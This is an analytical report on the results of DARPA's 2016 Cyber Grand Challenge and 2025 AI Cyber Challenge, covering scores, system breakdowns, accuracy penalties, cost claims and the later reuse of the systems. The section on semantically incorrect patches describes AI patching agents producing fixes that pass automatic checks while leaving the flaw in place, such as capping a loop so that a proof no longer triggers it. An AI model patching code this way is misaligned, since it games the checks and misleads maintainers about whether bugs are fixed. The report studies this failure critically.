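All these models are well behind those of late 2026, and much of the software around them was there to compensate for their weaknesses. Ranked lists of functions kept the code from large programs within the amount a model could read, and votes and repeated questions caught some of the models' hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems but still see a need for conventional tools alongside them, because models continue to hallucinate and to give different answers to the same question.

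## Reading the 2016 results

The scores in the Cyber Grand Challenge final were close. Crspy, in last place, earned 87% as many points as Mayhem, the winner. The table also compares each machine with an imaginary one that did nothing, and gives the ranks that Davidson published for each part of the score:

| Machine | Score | Compared with an idle machine | Defence | Attack | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
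| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,500 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,500 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,000 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,700 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −11,000 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,100 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,300 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

So the winner ranked sixth of seven in both attack and defence. The main reason is that it stopped working about halfway through.

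### The course of play

The final had 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95, which is probably why some accounts give 95. According to the archive of DARPA's final, play began just after 9 am in Las Vegas and ended at 6:13 pm, so it lasted about nine and a quarter hours.

The first successful attacks came in round 2, when Crspy, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish all broke the same program and Rubeus broke another, according to Lunge Technology. Attacks were most widespread over the next 20 rounds. In rounds 17 to 22, the machines had working attacks on six of the 15 programs in play. From round 38 to round 57, they never had working attacks on more than two programs at once.

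Mayhem built its lead during the busy period. From round 7 to round 26, it averaged about 570 more points a round than an idle machine would have earned. After round 29 it was about 11,700 points ahead of the idle machine, and that margin was slightly smaller at the end, 66 rounds later.

Two rivals scored far below an idle machine for a few rounds. Rubeus earned 4,786 points in rounds 26 to 29, when an idle machine would have earned 11,100. If it had matched the idle machine in those rounds, it would have finished third and won $750,000. Mechanical Phish was only 21 points behind Xandra after round 37, but in rounds 40 to 42 it earned about 4,900 fewer points than an idle machine would have. The causes are not clear from the scores, but taking many programs offline to patch them, or installing bad patches, would have had this effect.

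DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning but needed until 7 August to verify that Mechanical Phish was third.

### When and why Mayhem stalled

Accounts differ on when the stall began. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, a thread on the security mailing list Dailydave, Nighswander (2017) wrote that his team's machine started degrading around round 30. Dark Reading reported a crash more than halfway through the contest.

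The scores suggest that both are right. In round 22, Mayhem earned 819 points more than an idle machine would have, but by round 30 it had no advantage left. Some of that decline may have occurred because programs it had broken left the game. Mayhem had a few slightly better rounds up to round 37, and the last likely sign of activity before the end came in round 49. One program was under successful attack in that round, so an idle machine would have earned 2,900 points. Mayhem earned exactly 2,800, as it would have if it had just replaced that program and taken it offline.

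Mayhem's score in each round from 50 to 94 was within 22 points of the idle machine's, and from round 71 to round 94 the two scores were identical. Mayhem was therefore slow from about round 30 and effectively idle from about round 50, for nearly half the contest.

The team noticed the problem when Mayhem's network traffic stopped. Nighswander told Vamosi that Mayhem always sent something to its rivals, even when it had no working attack. The team asked DARPA to reboot the machine. DARPA paused the game and checked its own equipment, but refused because it found no fault in the hardware or the contest software. Walker, the programme manager, said that full autonomy sometimes means that "autonomous systems fail".

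Officials apparently told the team that Mayhem was trying to send updates for rounds that were already over. In round 60, for example, it might have been dealing with round 58, and DARPA's interface rejected late updates. The team's best explanation, which fits the symptoms well, is that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it and the backlog kept growing. One of the team's theories is that a disk failure in the main database computer slowed everything down. But the cause remains unknown because the team had kept few logs, since it could not fix anything during the contest and did not expect to run the machine again.

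The machine had also never played a game that long. Another team member told Vamosi that the fault seemed to appear only after a certain time, and that engineers would normally find and fix such a problem by introducing a system gradually.

Mayhem briefly became active again near the end. Nighswander recalled that it made a submission about ten rounds late, for a program that happened to still be in play. This may explain why Mayhem earned 100 points less than an idle machine in the last round. If the submission was a patch, it would have taken the program offline and lowered Mayhem's score.

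The team thought it had lost and gave away the T-shirts it had brought. Meanwhile, the audience was watching a replay of the early rounds, and the presenters asked the team's leader, Alex Rebert, how he felt about his growing lead. He could not tell them what had happened later. The team then began to work out that an idle machine still earned points and its early lead might be enough.

In fact, the lead grew for much of the time that Mayhem was idle:

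| After round | Mayhem's lead over Xandra |
| --- | --- |
| 22 | 4,345 |
| 37 | 8,829 |
| 60 | 9,899 |
| 83 | 10,204 |
| 95 | 8,006 |

Over the last 58 rounds, Xandra gained only 823 points on a machine that did almost nothing, and Mechanical Phish fell another 6,740 points behind it.

Rebert gave two reasons: Mayhem lost no points through patches that slowed or broke its programs, and rivals had few working attacks to use against it. He wondered whether there were fewer attacks partly because Mayhem had stopped making them. That is possible, since rivals could copy attacks from the network traffic. But the programs also changed during the day, so the two effects cannot be separated using the scores.

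### How an idle machine would have come third

The blogger who calculated that an idle machine would have come third worked from the score files that DARPA released. The files contain running totals, so the blogger first subtracted each round's total from the next to get the points for a single round. They also list the programs in play and the result of every attack. If an attack on a program worked against any machine, the blogger assumed that it would have worked against the idle one too:

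```
idle score = 200 × programs nobody broke
           + 100 × programs somebody broke
```

In round 22, for example, machines broke six of the 15 programs, so an idle machine would have earned 9 × 200 + 6 × 100 = 2,400 points. A perfect machine would have earned 15 × 400 = 6,000.

If each program is counted once for every round it was in play, there were 1,422 chances to score and a maximum of 1,422 × 400 = 568,800 points. At least one competitor had a working attack in only about 260 of these cases, or 18%. The idle machine's total is therefore about 258,500 points, or 45% of the maximum, compared with 47% for Mayhem, the winner.

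The blogger gave two caveats. The calculation relies on DARPA's scores without auditing them, and it could overstate the idle machine's score. An attack that failed because all the real machines had patched the program might have worked against one that never patched, but the files record it as a failure.

The second caveat matters less for the later rounds, because Mayhem was then almost an idle machine itself. Any attack a rival sent it that worked only on unpatched programs would generally have succeeded and appeared in the files. Mayhem's score matched the calculated one exactly for 24 rounds in a row, which supports this.

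In the first half, the error could be large enough to change the result. The idle machine finished only about 4,000 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. It would have fallen to fourth if attacks had worked in 41 of the about 580 first-half cases where the files record no working attack. So third place is uncertain, but an idle machine would clearly have been competitive with most of the finalists.

The blogger still thought the design was sound. DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to prove and patch it, and only a machine that did both could consistently earn high scores. In the blogger's view, an idle machine did well because the task was very hard and the systems were incomplete. The blogger also suspected that teams paid too little attention to attack and availability because they were unsure about the rules.

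Many unpatched programs survived because they were hard to exploit. The scoring rules gave a machine that did nothing the same 200 points as one that had correctly repaired the program.

### Did the ranking measure skill at analysis?

Team Shellphish says that Mechanical Phish had the highest number of successful exploits of any machine and the fewest programs exploited by rivals. The team blames its third place on game strategy. Davidson also ranks Mechanical Phish first in attack, but ranks his own team's Xandra first in defence. Both teams could be right about defence, because the score counts every round in which a rival exploited a program, while Team Shellphish counted the programs exploited.

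Mechanical Phish exploited 15 different programs and Mayhem exploited 11, according to Nighswander, who joked about his own lack of bias. Mayhem took about half the time, so it may have been the better attacker while it was working. A fair comparison would require Mechanical Phish's count at the point when Mayhem stalled.

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, doubted that the final scores were much use for such comparisons. In April 2017, in the Dailydave thread where Auto had passed on Eagle's summary of the final, Aitel asked whether the competitors really differed. He wanted to know whether Mayhem could find any type of bug that Shellphish's open-source tools could not, or whether the final score was "essentially noise for the thing we actually care about". He also asked how much symbolic execution had added to fuzzing, and which bugs nobody could find.

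In *CGC Wrapup Video* that August, Aitel (2017) added that the game weighted performance so heavily that the scores obscured the information he needed. He thought it was telling that Mayhem had won while "basically off for half the contest".

Mayhem's victory supports him, since Mayhem won by starting strongly and then running undamaged programs for hours. The order of the other six machines fits his complaint less well, because it nearly matches their order in defence, with only Jima and Crspy swapped. But a machine could defend itself well through general hardening without finding a single flaw, so even this part of the ranking is weak evidence of skill at analysis.

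Aitel also objected that the machines could see one another's attacks, so the results didn't separate what a machine had found from what it had copied. Jordan Wiens, who helped make a video analysis of the final, confirmed that copying was possible. A machine with good tools could replay the traffic against its own copy of a program and identify the attacks that worked. Wiens also identified Rubeus as the machine that planted fake flaws in its patches. He had seen rivals give up a working attack to pursue a fake flaw, which cost them points and protected a program that was still vulnerable.

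The archive can rule out copying in some cases. Three machines first broke the program CROMU_00055 in the same round, round 2, although Aitel thought that Shellphish's had been the first. An attack took a round to go into effect, so all three machines had submitted theirs before any had succeeded, and they must have found the flaw independently. When an attack began to work only after a rival's had succeeded, the dates alone cannot rule out copying.

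Chris Eagle, who had helped design the scoring, answered some of the questions about data. When another participant complained that DARPA had not released its scoring code or the version of the operating system used in the final, Eagle replied that researchers needed the code only to repeat the performance measurements. They could replay most of the successful proofs on public virtual machines, although some proofs depended on how the processors in the final identified themselves. In August, Eagle (2017, *CGC Wrapup Video*) pointed Aitel to the public archive and said that he had raw data to answer some of the other questions and would post it if he could put it in a useful form.

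These answers make it possible to study what the machines broke, but they do not justify the ranking. To compare how well the machines analyze programs, someone would have to run each one separately on the same set, without access to the others' traffic. Aitel asked whether any team had repaired its machine and run it this way.

Some of the most impressive behaviour barely registers in the final scores. Wiens described an exchange between two machines that he did not name:

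1. The attacker exploited a buffer overflow to steal bytes from the secret page, and disguised the page's address in its message.
2. The defender submitted a patch as quickly as the rules allowed. The patch stopped the program from running code on the stack.
3. The attacker changed its exploit to use fragments of code already in the program. This got around the patch, but the page's address was now visible in the traffic.
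4. The defender installed a filter that blocked messages containing the start of that address, and the attack stopped working.

Wiens said that all this took less time than even very good human attackers would have needed for the first exploit, at least if they were using unfamiliar tools under pressure. But he did not know why the machines had acted as they did, and neither did some of the teams he asked. The defender's patch was part of a standard set that it applied to various programs. The exchange may therefore have been a chance interaction between two fixed routines, with neither machine reasoning about the other's last move.

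### Mayhem against human teams

The human capture-the-flag game at DEF CON began the day after the final and lasted three days. Walker said it would be "shocking" if Mayhem finished anywhere but last, though he thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes.

Legitimate Business Syndicate had changed its game so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could play. All the programs ran on DECREE, and teams submitted their patches and attacks through an interface like the one in DARPA's final, with a version added for people. The organisers had used some DECREE programs in their qualifier, which gave the human teams time to build tools. They also relaxed the autonomy rule to let some of Mayhem's developers look after it.

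The programs were a much harder test for Mayhem than those in DARPA's final. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Nighswander estimates that there were a dozen or fewer, all very hard. He remembers DARPA's final as having about 100, mostly easy or medium.

Mayhem finished last of 15. Brumley gives its score as 72,047, which was 1,321 points behind the team above it. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon, won with 113,555. Mayhem's score was 63% of PPP's, but this probably overstates how well it did, because a team could earn points in DARPA's format without doing anything.

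PPP also had an unusual advantage. Nighswander was its captain, and had spent two years working on Mayhem and the contest's platform.

Mayhem was not always in last place. Brumley writes that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, and Rebert remembers it as second or third from last for the main part of the contest.

Technical problems make the result hard to interpret. DARPA's contractors were so worried about leaks that they didn't share their software with the DEF CON organisers, who had to write their own version of the interface. The organisers had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Their records of network traffic reversed the sender and receiver, so an attack on Mayhem looked like one that Mayhem had sent.

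The human players noticed the mistake and swapped the two. Mayhem could not recognise an error in the game's rules, and could not make sense of the traffic until Rebert spent a night correcting the problem. It then found a few more crashes. Mayhem's last place therefore reflects a handicap unrelated to finding flaws, but its score also includes some human help.

One of Mayhem's attacks surprised PPP. A flaw in one program let an attacker write a single zero byte outside a buffer. PPP could use it to crash the program, but to score it had to control both a register and the address where the program would continue running. PPP member George Hotz was still working on an exploit when Mayhem used one against his team.

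In Mayhem's exploit, the zero byte changed the end of a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong values from the stack. This scrambled its variables and left it open to a second attack. Brumley says the program's state at this point was far too complicated for a person to follow, and that Mayhem worked it out in a fraction of a second.

Human teams also used Mayhem's patches. Nighswander says PPP copied them many times and saw other teams do the same. PPP knew the patches contained no back doors, because Mayhem's developers had left them out for fear that one might go wrong.

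One human team brought its own machine from DARPA's final and finished tenth. This was evidently Shellphish, which is tenth in Brumley's table with 78,044 points. Rebert pointed out that such a result cannot show how much the machine contributed, because the people on a mixed team may be the reason it does well or badly.

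## Reading the 2025 results

Team Atlanta won the AIxCC final with nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits, the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues give this breakdown of the scores:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF verdicts | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
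| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

The first four columns already include the deductions for inaccuracy. Excluding Lacrosse, the teams' proof scores were fairly close, from 48 to 80 points. Their patch scores ranged from 14 to 171, and nearly all the bundles also depended on a patch, so patching separated the teams much more than finding flaws did.

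### 54 of 63 flaws

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 known flaws and patched 43. At the results ceremony, Carney gave the total as 70, which made the rates 77% and 61%. DARPA later added a note to its announcement saying that the organisers had reviewed the total and reduced it to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA did not explain in the note why the total fell by seven. The old figures are still in circulation. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish's system drew on, gives 77%.

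DARPA's corrected announcement contains another slip. It says that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 known flaws. Of the 54 that the systems found, they patched 80%. The announcement's figure of 25% for the semifinal is also a share of all the flaws:

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
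| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The larger improvement was therefore in finding flaws, although DARPA's main aim had been to improve patching. The comparison is also a poor measure of how much the systems themselves had improved, because in the final they had more time, about nine times the model budget per challenge and three rehearsals, and they no longer had to deal with the Linux kernel.

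The 24 scored repositories contain about 9.6 million lines of code, although DARPA said the systems analysed 54 million. DARPA probably counted a project again each time it appeared in a challenge. Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges, would then account for 34 million by itself.

### 18 real flaws or 25

In August 2025, DARPA reported that the systems had also found 18 real flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in their 2026 study, 10 in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects. Every system found at least one.

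Neither source explains the difference. DARPA announced its figure while the organisers were still reporting the flaws to maintainers, whereas Zhang and colleagues had the complete contest database and months to study it. The total also depends on which crashes are judged to have the same cause. Nine of the 25 are in PDFBox, and a slightly different rule for grouping crashes could change that number. The later count is probably better.

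The teams' own totals can't simply be added together, because several systems found the same flaws. Team Atlanta counts six for its system, and All You Need Is Fuzzing Brain's *Our Key Achievements* also lists six, four of which other teams found too. One of DARPA's 18 was not strictly new, because systemd's maintainers independently found and fixed it at about the same time.

Most of these flaws look less serious than the word "zero-day" suggests. Zhang and colleagues list them by symptom, with only two as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. Four are integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its variable. Most of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or stack space, which might let an attacker shut down a service but would not normally let them take it over. Such results are expected because the contest accepted any reproducible crash.

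The systems patched 12 of the 25 real flaws (48%), compared with 68% of the known ones. DARPA's earlier count was 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java projects. Three of those patches came without a proof that the flaw existed.

### Breakdowns

Most of what is known about how the final went comes from a study that Zhang and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its authors are not independent. Ten of the 21 belonged to Team Atlanta, three to the FuzzingBrain team and two to Lacrosse, and the other six work for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. ARPA-H and Team Atlanta paid for the research. The scores come from the official database, and the authors sent draft sections to all seven teams, three of which confirmed them. The study's explanations for the scores deserve more caution, particularly where they favour the winner.

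According to the study, reliability accounts for most of the gap between the teams. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored in all seven phases of the round. Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system was largely inactive after the early phases.

Lacrosse's scheduling computer had run out of memory. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the full scan of Wireshark in the third phase filled Buttercup's and RoboDuck's disks, but the logs are too incomplete to confirm this.

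The size of the Wireshark build is also uncertain. According to the study, the compiled files needed about 1 TB. But an earlier draft gave 455 MB for each of the 47 harnesses, or about 21 GB in total, and the final version also mentions 20.9 GB "across 47 harnesses". The 1 TB figure may therefore be a mistake. Even so, a system that kept separate builds for several sanitizers, fuzzers and computers could have filled its disks.

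Whatever the cause, a breakdown at that point could lose a team many points. Wireshark's seven challenges contained 12 known flaws, worth up to 144 points for proofs, patches and bundles, and Team Atlanta led Trail of Bits by 173 points. In an early analysis, Team Atlanta said Atlantis had done well on Wireshark where others struggled.

Buttercup's early success was a poor guide to its reliability. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, it was the best system in the first rehearsal, finding and patching a flaw in both challenges using about $1,000 of its $30,000 budget, but it "crashed hard" in the second, larger rehearsal.

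42-b3yond-6ug's system, BugBuster, kept running but lost most of its patch points because of the bug in its submission code. It proved 41 flaws, two fewer than Atlantis, but only three of its patches scored, and it finished sixth. By a rough calculation, if it had patched the flaws it found half as often as Atlantis did, it would have scored about 220 points, about the same as Trail of Bits. The team had put stability first, but lkmidas writes that the team usually restarted its tests whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran for long without interruption.

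Atlantis, the winning system, was not supposed to patch the harnesses, so Team Atlanta set it to skip any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had given the test projects names such as "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". The rule would have matched every file in a project with such a name, and Atlantis would have patched nothing there. Patches and bundles earned 307 of its 393 points. The team fixed the rule and later learned that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

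### An accuracy penalty worth $1.5 million

The penalty for inaccurate submissions changed the ranking in only one place, dropping Theori below Trail of Bits. Without penalties, Theori would have scored 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Theori instead finished 8.7 points behind and received $1.5 million rather than $3 million.

| Team | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of score lost |
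| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 0.3% |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 7.2% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 10.7% |

Theori proved more flaws than Trail of Bits and had one more correct patch. But a maintainer who received its 63 patches would have had to reject about two-thirds of them. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of submissions on a few challenges, and suspect that RoboDuck was writing patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Redundant patches also counted as inaccurate, so some of the rejected patches may have been sound.

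Team Atlanta calculated from Theori's overall accuracy of 44% that Theori had lost 9.6% of its points to the penalty. The true loss was smaller because the organisers applied the formula to each challenge separately, so a team's bad patches on one challenge did not reduce its points from the others.

Before the detailed data came out, Trail of Bits (2025) credited its second place to accuracy. The scores support this explanation for its lead over Theori, but not for its lead over the lower teams, since Shellphish was just as accurate and finished 83 points behind Trail of Bits.

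### What ordinary tools could have done

To judge how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried some simple tools on all 63. To find flaws, they ran several standard fuzzers in parallel, which shared inputs and used no language model. For patching, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's patching agents. They ran each tool three times, counted everything it solved in any run, and checked the patches by hand.

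The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They did well in C, with 30 of 40, and badly in Java, with 4 of 23. MultiRetrieval correctly patched 31 flaws and Claude Code 33, and between them they patched 36. The study's totals imply the following overlap with the seven contest systems:

| | Flaws found | Flaws patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By both the contest systems and the simple tools | 32 | 27 |
| Only by the contest systems | 22 | 16 |
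| Only by the simple tools | 2 | 9 |
| By neither | 7 | 11 |

The fuzzers' 54% is well above the 37% that all the systems together achieved in the semifinal, so part of the improvement between the two events probably came from easier flaws or from targets that were easier to run.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such simple methods, run reliably, could have placed in the top three. A rough calculation suggests that this is possible but not certain. Suppose a simple system submits everything a quarter of the way through each task. Each proof is then worth 1.75 points, and each correct patch adds 8.75, including the bundle. With proofs of 34 flaws, the system needs 18 correct patches to pass Theori's 210.7 points. The simple agents patched about half of all the flaws, which would mean 17 patches here. They would probably have patched a larger share of the flaws that fuzzers find, because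 those tend to produce clear crash reports. But the experiment combined three runs, and a real entrant gets only one.

The nine flaws that only the simple agents patched also point to problems outside the patching itself. The contest systems had never found some of these flaws and ran out of time on others. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time. In the experiment, MultiRetrieval patched one Wireshark flaw that it could not patch as part of Atlantis.

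Some systems also missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find, often for mundane reasons:

- **A second run.** One flaw in systemd crashes the program only the second time it processes the input. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that tried it only once threw away a valid proof.
- **The wrong sanitizer.** The only known flaw in the video decoder dav1d is an integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not detect. Buttercup was the only system that handled the flaw, using a different sanitizer.
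- **An unexpected fuzzer.** The PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of Jazzer and so bypassed the tools that the systems had installed.

### What the language models added

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers in the experiment missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these to language models. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which found several of the 22 by adding only models that wrote proofs to basic parallel fuzzing. But they did not test the systems with the models switched off, which would have measured the models' contribution directly.

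Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the change and work out an input to exploit it. Sometimes the program reached the flaw through a function pointer, a variable that determines which function runs next, so the path was not obvious from reading the code. In other cases the input had to be a valid spreadsheet, a PDF containing a form, or text matching a particular pattern.

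The scores for proofs show the same split between languages:

| Team | Points for proofs in C | Points for proofs in Java |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 22.6 | 29.7 |

Theori and the FuzzingBrain team relied most on models to find flaws, and they had the two highest scores in Java. BugBuster, which relied on fuzzing, earned more than twice as many points as either in C. The scores by language exaggerate the difference, because all of Wireshark's flaws were in C and came late, but the fuzzers' results outside the contest fit the same pattern.

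Models added little to the judging of SARIF reports. BugBuster did best, with 10 correct verdicts out of 13, and Shellphish had nine. Always answering "correct" would have scored eight. With so few reports, a lead of one or two is almost no evidence of better judgment.

### Flaws that nobody found

Seven flaws were missed by both the contest systems and the fuzzers. Two of them were the last puzzles in the curl series. Zhang and colleagues found that models made mistakes in the calculations these two required, and suggest having the models check each step with a tool.

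Most of the others seem to have been in PDFBox, in a single harness that extracts text. The organisers had planted six flaws that could be reached through it, four that make the program run too long and two that use up its memory. A program that runs out of time leaves little evidence of where it got stuck, so such flaws are hard to tell apart. The easiest flaw also got in the way of the rest, because once the fuzzer found inputs that triggered it, runs kept ending there before reaching anything deeper.

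A human tester would repair the first flaw and keep testing the repaired program. No system in the final did this, although all seven could write patches. A wrong patch might have hidden other flaws or introduced new ones, and the teams apparently judged this approach too complicated and risky.

Of the 11 flaws that nobody patched correctly, Zhang and colleagues describe seven, all in Java. Four are infinite loops. The others are an integer overflow, a disguised backdoor that crashes Java itself, and a text pattern that takes extremely long to check against certain inputs. Most of the seven produce a poor crash report or none, and the patching agents relied heavily on crash reports to find the cause of a flaw.

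### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

A semantically incorrect patch passes the automatic checks but leaves the cause in place or changes what the program should do. Endless loops attract a typical example. In simplified form, an agent might write:

```java
int steps = 0;
while (node != null && steps++ < 1000)
    node = node.getParent();
```

The loop now ends after 1,000 steps, so the proof no longer works. But the program still accepts the malformed file that made it loop forever, and it may give wrong results for a valid file with more than 1,000 levels.

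Experts who read the simple agents' patches found many mistakes of this kind. Some patches changed a program's behaviour in ways that its tests did not cover. One for the image library libavif gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, because each pixel's colour depends partly on its neighbours. Another, for Commons Compress, was supposed to stop links from leading out of a folder, but it also rewrote harmless links. Other patches added new bugs. One stopped systemd from releasing the same memory twice by removing a call that releases it, which caused a memory leak. AIxCC (2025) had banned the extreme version of this fix, deleting every such call, as a "Superman" defence.

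Zhang and colleagues give the error rates as 38% for Claude Code and 46% for MultiRetrieval, against 16–21% for the more accurate contest systems. This looks like a large improvement, but the two pairs of figures measure different things:

| | Simple agents | Contest systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the figure counts | Flaws for which a patch passed the automatic checks | Patches submitted |
| Wrong | 20 of 53 and 26 of 57 | 6 of 37 (Team Atlanta) and 5 of 24 (Trail of Bits) |
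| What counts as wrong | An expert found the patch semantically incorrect | The patch did not score |
| Which flaws | All 63 | Those the system chose to patch |

The first row is an inference from the totals. Claude Code's 33 correct patches and 20 errors add up to 53, and MultiRetrieval's 31 correct patches and 26 errors add up to 57.

A patch in the contest could fail to score because it didn't build, a rival's proof still worked against it, or it repeated another patch. None of these necessarily makes a patch semantically incorrect in the study's sense, so the 16–21% figure may overstate that problem. The figure could also understate it if the organisers' review after the round was less strict than the experts' reading. The contest systems also had an easier set of flaws to patch, because they submitted patches mainly for flaws they had managed to prove.

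The figures therefore cannot show that the contest systems halved the error rate. The contest systems did patch 16 flaws that the simple agents did not, which is better evidence that they were more careful. For several of these flaws, a simple agent had written an incomplete patch or changed the program's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues credit three practices of the more accurate systems: testing each patch on several proofs, fuzzing the patched program, and having a model review the result. Shellphish had no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11 patches.

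### The claim of $152 per task

DARPA announced that the systems cost an average of about $152 per "competition task", a fraction of the cost of traditional methods. Carney's slides define the figure more precisely as the cost per success, meaning a proof, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. Neither the slides nor the announcement shows the calculation.

At DARPA's figure of $152 per success, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. The tables in Zhang and colleagues' study add up to only 431 correct submissions across all seven teams, excluding duplicates: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 38 SARIF verdicts and 91 bundles. That is about $830 per success, more than five times DARPA's figure. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues published this calculation, and DARPA may have defined success differently.

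One possible explanation is that DARPA counted duplicate proofs. Lacrosse's system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which would account for half of the 2,360. If so, one system's malfunction made the contest look cheaper. This is a guess, but someone might be able to check it using the software that computed the final scores, which AIxCC has published.

The cost of a correct patch is a more useful measure for a maintainer. The first column below comes from Trail of Bits, except that Lacrosse's figure corrects a mistake in addition. The second divides each team's total spending by its number of correct patches:

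| Team | Cost per point | Cost per correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | $263 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $181 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $151 | $1,600 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $490 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $425 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $379 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $806 | $7,700 |

These sums include finding the flaws and searching projects that had none, but not the wages of the people who built the systems. They also exclude the work of sorting good patches from bad ones, which would have been considerable with Theori's cheap but often inaccurate output.

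DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Bounties range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, and the three prize-winning systems' costs of $1,600 to $3,300 per correct patch fall within that range. However, a bounty usually pays for a flaw that matters in real software, while most of these patches fixed flaws that the organisers had planted.

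## Using the systems and challenges after the contests

The seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, as the rules required, but few people outside the teams could run them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), a talk by a Team Atlanta member, reports that two of the seven code repositories had since been archived, three were inactive and two were still active.

The main obstacle to reusing the systems was that the teams had built them for a cloud platform that closed after the final. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven systems. Atlantis, the winner, needs more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure and 42 terabytes of storage, and it requests more computers from Azure while running. The systems also expected to exchange tasks and results with the contest's interface. Running costs were another deterrent, since a system without spending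 limits could cost more than $1,000 an hour.

Four teams later released local versions of their systems or instructions for running them locally. These releases did not help researchers who wanted only part of a system. For example, a researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patcher would have had to rebuild one inside the other.

### How OSS-CRS runs them elsewhere

OSS-CRS, which Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech and Microsoft developed, is a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format and works in three steps:

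1. **Prepare.** OSS-CRS builds the system's own tools, which it can reuse for every target.
2. **Build.** It compiles the target, with whatever checking code the system needs.
3. **Run.** It starts one or more systems, each with a fixed share of processor cores and memory and a fixed budget for language models.

All requests to language models pass through one relay, which blocks any that would exceed the budget. The systems exchange inputs, proofs and patches through a shared folder, so one team's patcher can use crashes that another team's fuzzer found. To test a patch, OSS-CRS starts from a saved copy of the compiled program and rebuilds only what has changed.

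Adapting Atlantis took little work compared with building it. The multi-language part took about three person-days, the C part more than four and the Java part about one. Chin and colleagues replaced the code for Azure and for the contest's interface but kept most of the methods for finding flaws. They left out symbolic execution, which had trouble with the varied build processes of real projects and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

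Atlantis then searched for flaws in eight open-source projects, which ranged from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Each project got 24 hours on 16 processor cores and up to $50 for language models. Atlantis found ten new flaws, three of them severe, so the models cost at most $40 per flaw. In the 2025 final, Atlantis spent $29,400 on models.

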